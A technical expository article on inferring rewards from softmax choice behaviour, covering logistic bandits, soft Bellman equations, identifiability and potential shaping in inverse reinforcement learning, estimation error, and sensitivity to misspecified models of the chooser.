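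In units where the threshold is 1, the reward gap equals the average of the choices, each coded as +1 or −1, divided by the average decision time. Sawarni and colleagues use this identity to build an estimator whose variance grows linearly with the size of the rewards, rather than exponentially as it does with choices alone. For one pair with a scaled gap of 10, their large-sample formula implies that estimating the gap with a 10% standard error takes about 20 timed choices, instead of 22,000 untimed ones.

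This very large reduction in the number of choices needed depends on the model of deliberation being right. The observer must also subtract the time people spend reading the question, which the main analysis assumes is known. Sawarni and colleagues designed their estimator so that small errors in estimated average times have little effect on the estimated rewards, and it outperformed estimation from choices alone on simulated data and on an image-preference task. A person may still answer quickly because they are bored rather than because they strongly prefer one option.

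### The exponential constant in logistic bandits

The same curvature appears in research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly picks an action, observes a random payoff, and tries to maximize its total payoff. In a logistic bandit, each action is a vector x with d entries, and its payoff is 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)) and 0 otherwise, where θ is unknown. A typical example is an online advertiser choosing which advertisement to show, with a click as the payoff. The click probability has the same form as in a softmax choice between clicking and not clicking, with a scaled gap of xᵀθ.

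Researchers judge such programs by their regret, the total expected payoff lost over T rounds by not always taking the best action. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) observe that the regret bounds for earlier algorithms all contain a constant κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the permitted actions and values of θ. κ is at least exp(|xᵀθ|) for every permitted action x. If advertisements get a click once in 1,000 views, κ is about 1,000.

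This κ is large when the logistic curve is flat. For a scaled gap of 10, 1/(p(1 − p)) is about 22,028, so the Cramér–Rao bound requires at least that many choices for a standard error of 1.

Ignoring logarithms, the earlier bounds grew like κd√T. Faury and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, because where the curve is flat, θ is hard to estimate but errors in it hardly affect the payoff. Previous proofs had combined the steepest slope anywhere with the flattest, although no single action has both. Faury and colleagues instead worked with the slope near each action, and used the kind of inequality Bach had applied to logistic regression to limit how fast that slope can change. One of their algorithms has a regret bound of order d√T + κd², again ignoring logarithms. Because κ no longer multiplies √T, it matters little once T is well above κ², which means millions of rounds when κ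 is 1,000.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) proves a regret bound whose main term is d√(T/κ\*), where κ\* is 1/(p(1 − p)) at the best action, and a matching lower bound. In the long run, a flat curve at the best action therefore reduces regret, because the program mostly plays actions near the best one, and these have almost the same expected reward when the curve is flat there.

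The old constant, κ, still appears in a second term, which covers an initial phase. Abeille and colleagues attribute this term to what they call detrimental actions. The reward from these actions is almost always 0, so trying them gives almost no information, and the program may have to try many before it finds a good action. When the actions fill a ball around zero, this phase is short and κ does not worsen the regret. In the least favourable sets of actions, the second term is as large as in the earlier paper. Abeille and colleagues also cite a 2019 construction by Dong and colleagues in which κ is so large compared with T that every program's regret grows in proportion to T.

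A bandit program can avoid most of the effect of κ because it doesn't need to know θ where the curve is flat, but an observer who wants to recover the reward itself does. Shah and colleagues prove that if the rewards have no known limit, every estimator has infinite worst-case error, no matter which comparisons the observer collects or how many.

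## What changes when each choice affects later ones?

When a choice affects which options come later, a softmax chooser's probabilities depend on long-run value instead of immediate reward. An observer can still infer differences in long-run value from the choices, but many more reward functions could produce them. There is now one undetermined number for every situation the chooser can be in, instead of the one additive constant that was undetermined with a single menu.

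The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the chooser is in a state s, which includes everything relevant about the current situation, and takes an action a. They receive a reward r(s,a) and move to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. A policy now consists of one probability distribution π(a|s) for each state.

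For example, suppose someone spends each day either at home or at the beach, and decides each evening where to spend the next day. The state is where they are today, and the action is where they go next. They get a reward of 1 for each day at the beach and 0 for each day at home, whatever they decide in the evening. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, how often do they choose the beach?

### The soft Bellman equations

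Suppose the chooser maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus 1/β times the entropy of their choice at every step. Let V(s) be the highest total they can expect from state s onwards. Taking action a gives an immediate reward and then, on average, the discounted value of the next state, so its long-run value is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The chooser in state s then faces an ordinary one-step problem, with Q(s,a) in the place of the reward. The earlier results for one menu give

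V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s,a)) and π(a|s) = exp(β (Q(s,a) − V(s))).

These are the soft Bellman equations. They define V in terms of itself, but they have only one solution. If two candidates for V differ by at most x in every state, the long-run values Q computed from them differ by at most γx, and the log-sum-exp can't enlarge that difference. Repeating the substitution therefore shrinks the difference toward zero.

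Gumbel noise leads to the same equations if the chooser draws fresh noise for every action at every step and takes future draws into account. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model, and a well-known example is Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same mathematical object from different starting points.

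In the beach example, both places offer the same two destinations, so V(beach) exceeds V(home) by today's reward of 1. Choosing the beach for tomorrow has a long-run value 0.9 higher than choosing home. The odds of choosing the beach are e^0.9, or 2.46 to 1, so the person chooses it 71% of the time. A person with γ = 0 would pick each destination half the time, because the evening's decision has no effect on today's reward.

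V includes the entropy bonus from future choices, so a state with ten equally good actions is worth 2.3/β more than a state with only one of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this chooser from a "Boltzmann-rational" one, who also chooses by softmax but values the future as if every later choice would be the best one, and so gives no extra value to states with more options. An observer therefore has to decide both how noisy a person's choices are and whether the person's plans allow for that noise.

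### All the rewards behind one policy

Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). Substituting this into the equation for Q and solving for the reward, we get

r(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The observer can learn π and the transition probabilities from a long enough record, but the record doesn't reveal V. Any function will do in its place. Pick an arbitrary number f(s) for each state and define

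R(s,a) = f(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′)].

If V = f, then Q(s,a) is f(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). The log-sum-exp of these values is f(s), because the probabilities add up to one, so f solves the soft Bellman equations and R leads to the policy π. Every reward that leads to π must have this form, with f equal to its own V, so the formula gives all of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and check it by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free.

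Two rewards that produce the same softmax policy differ by h(s) − γ E[h(s′)] for some function h, a change called potential shaping. Along any sequence of states, the discounted sum of h(s) − γh(s′) telescopes, leaving only h at the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the total reward of every plan that starts in a given state, so it doesn't favor any plan over another. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal for a chooser without noise. Many other changes to the reward also leave that chooser's best actions unchanged, whereas shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for a softmax chooser in a known environment.

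The table lists three rewards for the person who may go to the beach. The place reward is the original. Shaping it with h(beach) = −10 and h(home) = 0 gives the trip reward. Setting f = 0 gives the log-policy reward, R = log π.

| Today | Tomorrow | Place reward | Trip reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Home | Beach | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Beach | Home | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |
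| Beach | Beach | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |

Under the place reward, the person likes being at the beach. Under the trip reward, they have no preference between the two places, but they love setting out for the beach and hate going home. Yet all three rewards lead to the same policy of choosing the beach 71% of the time from either place. With the trip reward, someone at home gains 9 by leaving. But V(beach) is 9 lower than V(home), because the reward for each destination is 9 lower when they start from the beach. Discounting reduces that loss to 8.1, so the net advantage of choosing the beach is again 0.9. Anyone who read the trip reward as an ordinary one-step reward would expect this person to leave home 99.99% of the time.

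The log-policy reward makes V zero in every state, so a chooser with this reward behaves as if the future did not matter. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning (reward inference from sequential choices) fit probabilities proportional to exp(r(s,a)), which implicitly treats the observed person as short-sighted. This doesn't hurt the fit, because setting r to the log-policy reward reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly.

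### Two discount rates or two environments

A choice reflects both its immediate reward and the chooser's preferences over future states. To separate the two, Cao and colleagues consider two choosers who share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities.

In the beach example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 is enough to make the two rewards produce different choice probabilities. Under the place reward, the long-run value of choosing the beach is then 0.5 higher than that of choosing home, so the person chooses the beach 62% of the time. Under the trip reward, it is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 higher, so the person chooses the beach 98.9% of the time.

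The general condition involves the two sets of shaping terms. Let the second chooser have discount factor γ̃ and transition averages Ẽ. A change in the reward goes unnoticed only if it is a shaping term for both choosers, which means that there are functions w and w̃ with

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action. If this equation forces at least one of the functions to be constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems value-distinguishing, and they prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to one additive constant. (If the choosers don't in fact share a reward, there may be no reward that fits both.)

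For the beach, comparing the equation across destinations gives γ(w(beach) − w(home)) = γ̃(w̃(beach) − w̃(home)), and comparing it across starting places gives the same equation without the discount factors. Both can hold only if the differences are zero, so any two different values of γ are enough. But if actions don't affect the next state, changing the discount factor doesn't help. For example, if a diner's lunch today doesn't affect tomorrow's menu, their choices never reveal how much they value one day's menu relative to another's, however patient they are.

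Even when the condition holds, the recovered reward can be very sensitive to estimation errors. Cao and colleagues note that its stability depends mainly on whether this system of linear equations is well conditioned. In the beach example, V(beach) − V(home) equals the change in the log odds divided by the change in γ. If each log odds has a standard error of 0.1, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.35 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. When they are 0.9 and 0.89, the standard error is 14, although the true difference is only 1. Unlimited data would identify the reward in both cases, but realistic samples are too small to give a useful estimate in the second.

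A deadline can also help. If the reward is the same function at every step and the observer knows what the chooser receives at the end, choices just before the end depend mostly or entirely on immediate rewards. On the last evening, a person with the place reward would choose at random, while one with the trip reward would almost certainly leave home. Knowing that the reward depends only on the current state may also help. Of the rewards that fit the beach policy, only the place reward and its shifts by a constant have this property. Neither method works in every environment, and Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for each to work.

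### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. They treat each source as a function that maps a reward to what unlimited data of that kind would show. One source is "no more ambiguous" than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does. This is only a partial order, because two sources may each distinguish rewards that the other can't.

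Long-run values, softmax policies and best actions each leave the reward more ambiguous than the one before. Somebody who knew Q(s,a) for every state and action could work out the reward exactly from the soft Bellman equations. A softmax policy leaves more ambiguity because shaping can change the reward without changing the policy. The set of best actions for a chooser without noise leaves still more. Neither shaping nor doubling every reward changes that set, whereas doubling would change a softmax policy with a known β. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a source inherits all of its ambiguity, so no analysis of the best actions can recover the information lost by not seeing the probabilities.

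Another of their sources is a person's ranking of whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A person with the place reward would assign a total of 10 to a life spent entirely at the beach and 0 to one spent entirely at home. A person with the trip reward would assign 0 to both, because neither life involves a trip. This comparison can distinguish the two rewards, which observing daily choices never could, because the two lives start in different states and shaping shifts their totals by different amounts.

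They also let the reward depend on the state an action happens to lead to. Choices then reveal only the average reward over the possible next states. Someone who keeps buying lottery tickets shows that a ticket is worth its price to them, but not how much of that value comes from winning and how much from losing.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. One such use is comparing two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even though it may be very different from the true reward. Starting from home, always choosing the beach has a total discounted reward of 9 under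 the place reward, 9 under the trip reward and −3.41 under the log-policy reward. Always choosing home has totals of 0, 0 and −12.41, so the difference is 9 under each reward. This result no longer holds if the transitions or the discount factor change, as they might when the reward is used in a new environment.

An analyst who needs a single reward can impose a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and shows that exactly one of the rewards that could produce the observed policy meets this condition. The analyst can find it by estimating the policy and then solving a linear equation for long-run values under the reference policy. In a common special case, one "anchor" action in each state, such as doing nothing, has a reward of zero.

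The normalisation can determine what the reward seems to mean. If we set the reward for choosing home to zero, the beach policy implies a reward of 0.9 for choosing the beach from either place. If we instead set the reward for staying put to zero, the same policy implies the trip reward, with its 9 and −9. Neither of these is the place reward. A normalisation recovers the true reward only if the true reward satisfies it, and we can't tell from the choices whether it does.

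An application by van der Laan and colleagues shows the difference between what is identified and what is not. They reanalysed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated how ruling out doctor's visits in the first three days would change value. Since people's patience cannot be inferred from their choices alone, they repeated the analysis with discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The estimated change in value was stable, at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.41. It is positive because it counts only average rewards, not the day-to-day influences (the Gumbel noise) that made some visits worthwhile. They also estimated a normalised reward, in which going to work without seeing a doctor counted as zero. But the reward for staying off work without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness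 was 0.18, 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the discount factor.

### Curvature for whole trajectories

With sequential data, an observer compares two rewards by how probable each makes the whole trajectory. The transition probabilities are the same under both rewards, so they cancel from the likelihood ratio. The KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions is therefore the sum, over steps, of the expected KL divergence between the two policies in the state the chooser has reached.

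Suppose the reward changes by a small amount Δ(s,a). Let Q_Δ(s,a) be the total discounted change in reward that follows from taking a in s and then continuing with the current policy. To first order, this is also the change in the softmax chooser's long-run value, because the slopes of the log-sum-exp are the current action probabilities. The one-step variance formula then applies in every state, with Q_Δ in the place of Δ:

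KL ≈ ½ β² Σ_t E[Var(Q_Δ(s_t, ·))],

where the variance is over actions drawn from the policy in state s_t, and the expectation is over the states that the chooser reaches at step t. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding Fisher matrix for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They also prove that its zero directions are exactly those that leave the distribution of trajectories unchanged, and that these directions are the same at every reward. If Δ is a shaping term, Q_Δ is the same for every action in a state, so the variance is zero.

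A reward change can now be hard to detect because it affects only rare actions or matters only in rarely visited states. The two frequencies multiply, so if the chooser is in some state 10% of the time and takes a certain action there 1% of the time, the observer sees that action once in 1,000 steps on average.

Long horizons magnify differences in reward. This makes small differences easier to detect in behaviour, but it pushes larger ones into the flat part of the softmax curve, where choice probabilities barely change. Suppose someone chooses between two permanent jobs, one of which is worth 0.1 more per day, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1. The long-run gap is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so this person takes the better job 99.995% of the time. By the earlier calculation for a single pair, estimating the gap to within 10% would take about 22,000 such choices. If the daily difference were only 0.024,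 the long-run gap would be 2.4 and 228 choices would be enough.

### Two estimators and their error

Researchers have two main ways to estimate a reward from trajectories. Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose softmax policy makes the observed actions most probable. The min-max method picks the reward under which the observed person, usually called the expert, falls least short of the best achievable result. It minimises

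J\*(r) − (average total reward of the observed trajectories),

where J\*(r) is the highest expected total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve under r. Well-known algorithms such as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning build on the min-max form.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods agree when the observer knows the expert's true distribution of trajectories. They work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, in which case the soft Bellman equations give

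r(s_t,a_t) − (1/β) log π(a_t|s_t) = V(s_t) − E[V(s_{t+1})].

When we sum over a trajectory, nearly everything on the right-hand side cancels. This leaves V at the starting state plus a series of luck terms, V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})], which measure how much better or worse the next state was than expected. The luck terms average to zero, so the expected negative log-likelihood is β times the expected min-max loss, and the same reward minimises both.

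The two methods agree exactly if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Otherwise they can differ, because luck need not average to zero in a finite sample. Suppose a driver takes an unreliable short cut that happened to be clear on most of the observed days. The min-max method compares the driver's actual travel times with what is achievable on average, so good luck can lead it to overestimate how much the driver values speed. Maximum likelihood uses only the decision to take the short cut. However, the min-max loss is convex, so an algorithm can reliably find its minimum, whereas the maximum-likelihood loss may not be convex.

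For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max method's errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. This applies to the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the fitted policy. It also applies to the squared error in the feature weights, provided that one measures it with the curvature H of the loss:

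(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ).

Here θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights and θ is the true vector, or the best-fitting one if no weights reproduce the expert exactly. With deterministic transitions, a correctly specified reward and d features, the KL divergence is of order d/n. Earlier error bounds typically shrank only like 1/√n and grew with the square of the number of steps. Earlier results on recovering the reward itself also required the expert to explore widely, whereas the new theorem assumes nothing about exploration.

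Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study one long record of N steps. Their method first estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, then selects the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares among all those that would produce this policy. The method therefore targets this least-squares reward, which may differ from the expert's true reward by a shaping term.

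Their bound limits the squared error averaged over the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there. For simple classes of policies, the bound shrinks like 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors and any error that arises because the class doesn't contain the expert's policy. It grows with the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, and with the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight in the sum of squares.

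If no action has a probability below α, the bound depends on α only through logarithms. At α = 0.001, log(1/α) is 6.9, whereas 1/α is 1,000. The logarithm comes from an inequality between two ways of comparing policies. If p is the expert's policy in some state and q is an estimate that never falls below α times p, then

E_p[(log(p/q))²] ≤ (log(1/α) + 2) KL(p‖q).

The left side is β² times the squared error in the estimated log-policy reward, averaged over the expert's actions. The right side is small whenever the estimated policy predicts the expert well. Selecting the least-squares reward is an orthogonal projection, so it can't increase the error measured with the same weights.

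### Why rare actions seem to cost less

These bounds for estimating the whole reward depend on rare actions only through a logarithm, or not at all. This seems to contradict the one-step result that the variance of an estimated reward gap contains 1/π(a) + 1/π(b), which is large when either action is rare.

The explanation is that the two measures weight errors differently. On the earlier menu of A, B and C, an error of 0.5 in C's reward adds 0.25 to an unweighted sum of squared errors. It adds only 0.0012 to an average over the chooser's own actions, because the chooser picks C in only one choice in 204.

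Weighting the squared errors by curvature, as measured by the Fisher matrix, has a similar effect. Once a convention such as centring fixes the additive constant, the large-sample covariance matrix of the estimated rewards is the inverse Fisher matrix divided by n. The weighting cancels the inverse, so the expected weighted error is the number of free rewards divided by n. The table compares this weighted error with the ordinary sum of squared errors in the centred rewards.

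| Probability of C | Curvature-weighted squared error | Unweighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0049 | 2/n | 139/n |
| 0.00049 | 2/n | 1,360/n |

Making C ten times rarer doesn't change the weighted error but makes the unweighted error nearly ten times larger. After 1,000 choices at the original probabilities, the weighted squared error is 0.002, but the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true rewards is typically about 0.37.

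So the bounds are compatible with the 1/π factor. Both weighted errors are small when the estimate predicts the expert's behaviour well, and large errors on rare actions barely affect that prediction. Converting a weighted bound into a bound for one action requires dividing by that action's frequency or, for curvature weights, by the smallest eigenvalue of H. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem also requires this eigenvalue to be positive, and the smaller it is, the more trajectories are needed before their main bound applies. Removing exploration assumptions therefore does not mean that the observer learns rewards where the expert rarely goes.

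Rare actions can again make estimates imprecise in the work of van der Laan and colleagues, who estimate single quantities, such as the value of a policy, instead of the whole reward. Their formula for the sampling error contains the ratio π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), where π₀ is the observed policy and π is the one being evaluated. If π takes an action half the time and the expert takes it once in 1,000 choices, the ratio is 500. For a single menu at β = 1, comparing "always take A" with "always take C" is the same as estimating the reward gap between A and C. Their formula then gives a variance of (1/π₀(A) + 1/π₀(C))/n, which equals the Cramér–Rao bound.

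A poor choice of normalisation can spread this problem to every action. If the anchor is an action the expert rarely takes, every other reward is measured relative to a badly estimated one. In the experiments of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, an earlier method with a fixed anchor performed worse when the anchor was rare or there were many actions. The paper's new method, which can pool information across actions, remained more stable.

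## What if the chooser does not follow a softmax rule?

If a chooser doesn't follow the softmax rule, an observer who assumes that they do will generally infer the wrong reward, even from unlimited data. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification. It does more harm when the gaps between rewards are large. Softmax turns all large gaps into nearly the same policy, so a slight misjudgement of how the chooser behaves in that range becomes a large error in the inferred reward.

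### Occasional random choices

Suppose someone chooses between two actions by softmax at β = 1, but 2% of the time their attention lapses and they pick at random. If p is the softmax probability of the better action, they take it with probability 0.98p + 0.01. An observer who doesn't know about the lapses infers that the reward gap equals the log odds of the choices.

| True gap | Probability of the better action, with lapses | Inferred gap |
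|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.873 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 0.98996 | 4.59 |
| 20 | 0.99000 | 4.60 |

The lapses lower the probability of the better action by 0.0046 when the gap is 1 and by 0.0100 when it is 10. Behaviour changes about twice as much when the gap is 10, but the error in the inferred gap is about 230 times as large. The inferred gap cannot exceed log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, because lapses alone produce the worse action once in 100 choices.

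A lapse rate of ε changes the probability p of choosing the better action by ε(½ − p). When this change is small, dividing it by the softmax slope p(1 − p) gives the approximate error in the inferred gap. For a true gap d, this error is approximately −ε sinh(d), where sinh(d) is half of exp(d) − exp(−d). While the error is small, its size grows almost exponentially with the gap.

As the observer collects more choices, the estimate converges to the wrong value. For a gap of 1, the bias is smaller than the sampling error until the observer has seen about 9,200 choices, so it hardly matters. For a gap of 10, the bias is 5.4, while the standard error after 1,000 choices is only 0.32.

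An observer can't detect lapses from a single pair of actions, because some reward gap fits any choice probability. Three items can reveal them. If A's reward exceeds B's by 5 and B's exceeds C's by 5, the observer infers a gap of 4.08 for each pair. These predict a gap of 8.17 between A and C, but comparing A and C directly gives 4.59. The observer can then add a lapse rate to the model. Comparing items with closer rewards also reduces the error. If the gap between A and C is split into four steps of 2.5, the observer infers 2.38 for each step. These add up to 9.5, which is much closer to the true gap of 10 than the 4.59 from the direct comparison.

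### When small modelling errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the chooser guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the chooser's real policy, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

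Their first answer is no. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a chooser who is as close to the assumed model as one likes, yet whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. In their example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a chooser with θ near 1 prefers high numbers and one with θ near 0 prefers low ones. The observer sees the single action a = 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the real chooser departs from softmax when θ is below 0.001, by making a tiny interval around 1 a billion times as likely as softmax would. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the chooser picks a number in it only about once in a million choices, so the KL divergence is minute. Yet θ may really be near 0. In general, the error can be at least half the width of the whole parameter range. (The theorem claims a somewhat larger error, which is impossible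 if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

Hong and colleagues consider this chooser contrived because its bias falls exactly on the actions the observer happened to see. But with a finite menu, rare actions can produce a similar effect without contrivance. In the lapse example with a gap of 10, the KL divergence of the assumed model from the real policy is only 0.044 nats, yet the inferred gap is wrong by 5.4.

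Their second result gives conditions for a bound. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × KL(real policy‖assumed model),

where the divergence is for the true reward, averaged over the states that the chooser visits.

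With unlimited data, the observer picks the parameters that maximise the average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood is lower at the true parameters by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true and fitted parameters. This drop equals the model's KL divergence at the true parameters minus its divergence at the fitted ones. Since KL divergence is never negative, the drop is at most the divergence at the true parameters. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times that divergence, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the error by only about 30%.

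For a softmax model of two actions at β = 1, c is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest gap the observer allows. The multiplier 2/c is 10 if gaps go up to 1, about 300 if they go up to 5, and 44,000 if they go up to 10. The bound is therefore useful only if the observer rules out gaps so large that the softmax probabilities barely change with the gap. In the lapse example, allowing gaps up to 10 guarantees only that the inferred gap is within 44 of the true one.

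The theorem as stated also requires the chooser's real policy to be log-concave, and the lapsing chooser's policy is not. The log-probability of their worse action falls as the gap widens, then levels off at log 0.01, but a concave curve cannot level off once it has started to fall. Hong and colleagues give another exception, a small grid in which moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

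Another bound limits the divergence that results when a person discounts the future differently from the model. It is proportional to the difference between the two discount factors, but the constant is very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500 nats.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In three 8-by-4 grids, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of each move going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer inferred the goal's value from their behavior, assuming they had neither bias. The error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence between the observer's model and the person's actual behavior. The same pattern appeared in Lunar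 Lander, a video game in which the observer inferred where the player was trying to land.

To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-optimal play towards the imitated policy, the error in the inferred landing site shrank, with no sudden failures. In all these tests, the observer had to infer only one number within a known, narrow range, so the tests could not have produced an error like the one for a gap of 10.

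### Which errors preserve the ranking of policies

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked instead whether the inferred reward leads to the right decisions. Suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational chooser, who plans as if every later choice would be the best one. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies whenever the real chooser takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Someone who lapses 2% of the time meets this condition, so the observer still identifies the best action, even though they underestimate large gaps.

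Ranking all policies correctly, including the bad ones, is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that with the Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if nothing but β is wrong in the model. The same holds for the model based on the soft Bellman equations. If the model instead assumes that people always take the best action, any error in it can lead to a wrong reward, even when the reward only needs to have the right optimal policies.

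None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that even a slightly wrong one can change the ranking of policies substantially, though they had at first expected the ranking to stay similar. They replace the yes-or-no criterion with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In large decision problems, two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.71 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that as long as actions affect what happens next, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee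 a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

The beach example shows why. The original reward is 1 for each day at the beach. At a discount factor of 0.9, potential shaping can turn it into 900 for setting out for the beach, −999 for going home and −99 for staying at the beach. The person still chooses the beach 71% of the time. At 0.91, the same shaped reward makes them choose home 99.99% of the time, because the gains and losses no longer cancel. If the person's discount factor is 0.91 but an observer assumes 0.9, the observer can't rule out rewards like this one, which rank the two destinations backwards for that person.

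But such extreme rewards matter only if the observer considers them possible. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on where the person is but mistakes 0.91 for 0.90, they infer a beach reward of 1.01 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid their negative results, if the restricted set includes the true reward.

They also prove that no continuous model, softmax included, guarantees a distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly off. For softmax, this failure happens where the choice probabilities are most sensitive to the scaled gap. If the gap is 0.01, the chooser takes the better action 50.25% of the time, and a bias of 0.3 percentage points towards the other action reverses the inferred preference. The distance ignores the size of rewards, so reversing even a tiny preference counts as the worst possible error.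 Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to the model without noise.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance, since two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely holds for sequential choices. These are fair criticisms of the bound. However, Skalse and Abate's own theorems describe what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward, so a single bad case can break the guarantee. The theorems don't show that inference usually fails, and Hong and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that it often succeeds.

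### A wrong β

With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, but it can seriously distort the reward when there are few choices, because β determines how much each choice counts as evidence.

Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true β is 1, so the chooser picks the lower-reward option in 27% of choices. The observer considers only two hypotheses, a gap of 1 and a gap of 0. The table shows how much evidence, in nats, the observer gets for a gap of 1 over a gap of 0.

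| Assumed β | From a correct choice | From a mistake | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | −0.051 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.566 | −1.434 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −9.307 | −2.00 |

An observer who assumes too low a β learns slowly, but the evidence still favours the right hypothesis on average. If the assumed β is more than about 2.2 times the true one, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis on average. At an assumed β of 10, one mistake outweighs 13 correct choices. The observer could avoid this error by considering smaller reward gaps, but a prior that fixes the size of the rewards may rule them out.

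*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. It also proves that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. The paper therefore recommends underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

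They tested this in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells, using 1,000 candidate rewards. Simulated people demonstrated a route, compared two routes or stopped a robot partway. To estimate β, the researchers gave each person four known rewards and collected five responses to each. They then collected five responses about the unknown reward and measured how much value an agent would lose by acting on the average inferred reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than a default of 1 and nearly as well as the true value. The default did little harm when it was lower than the true β.

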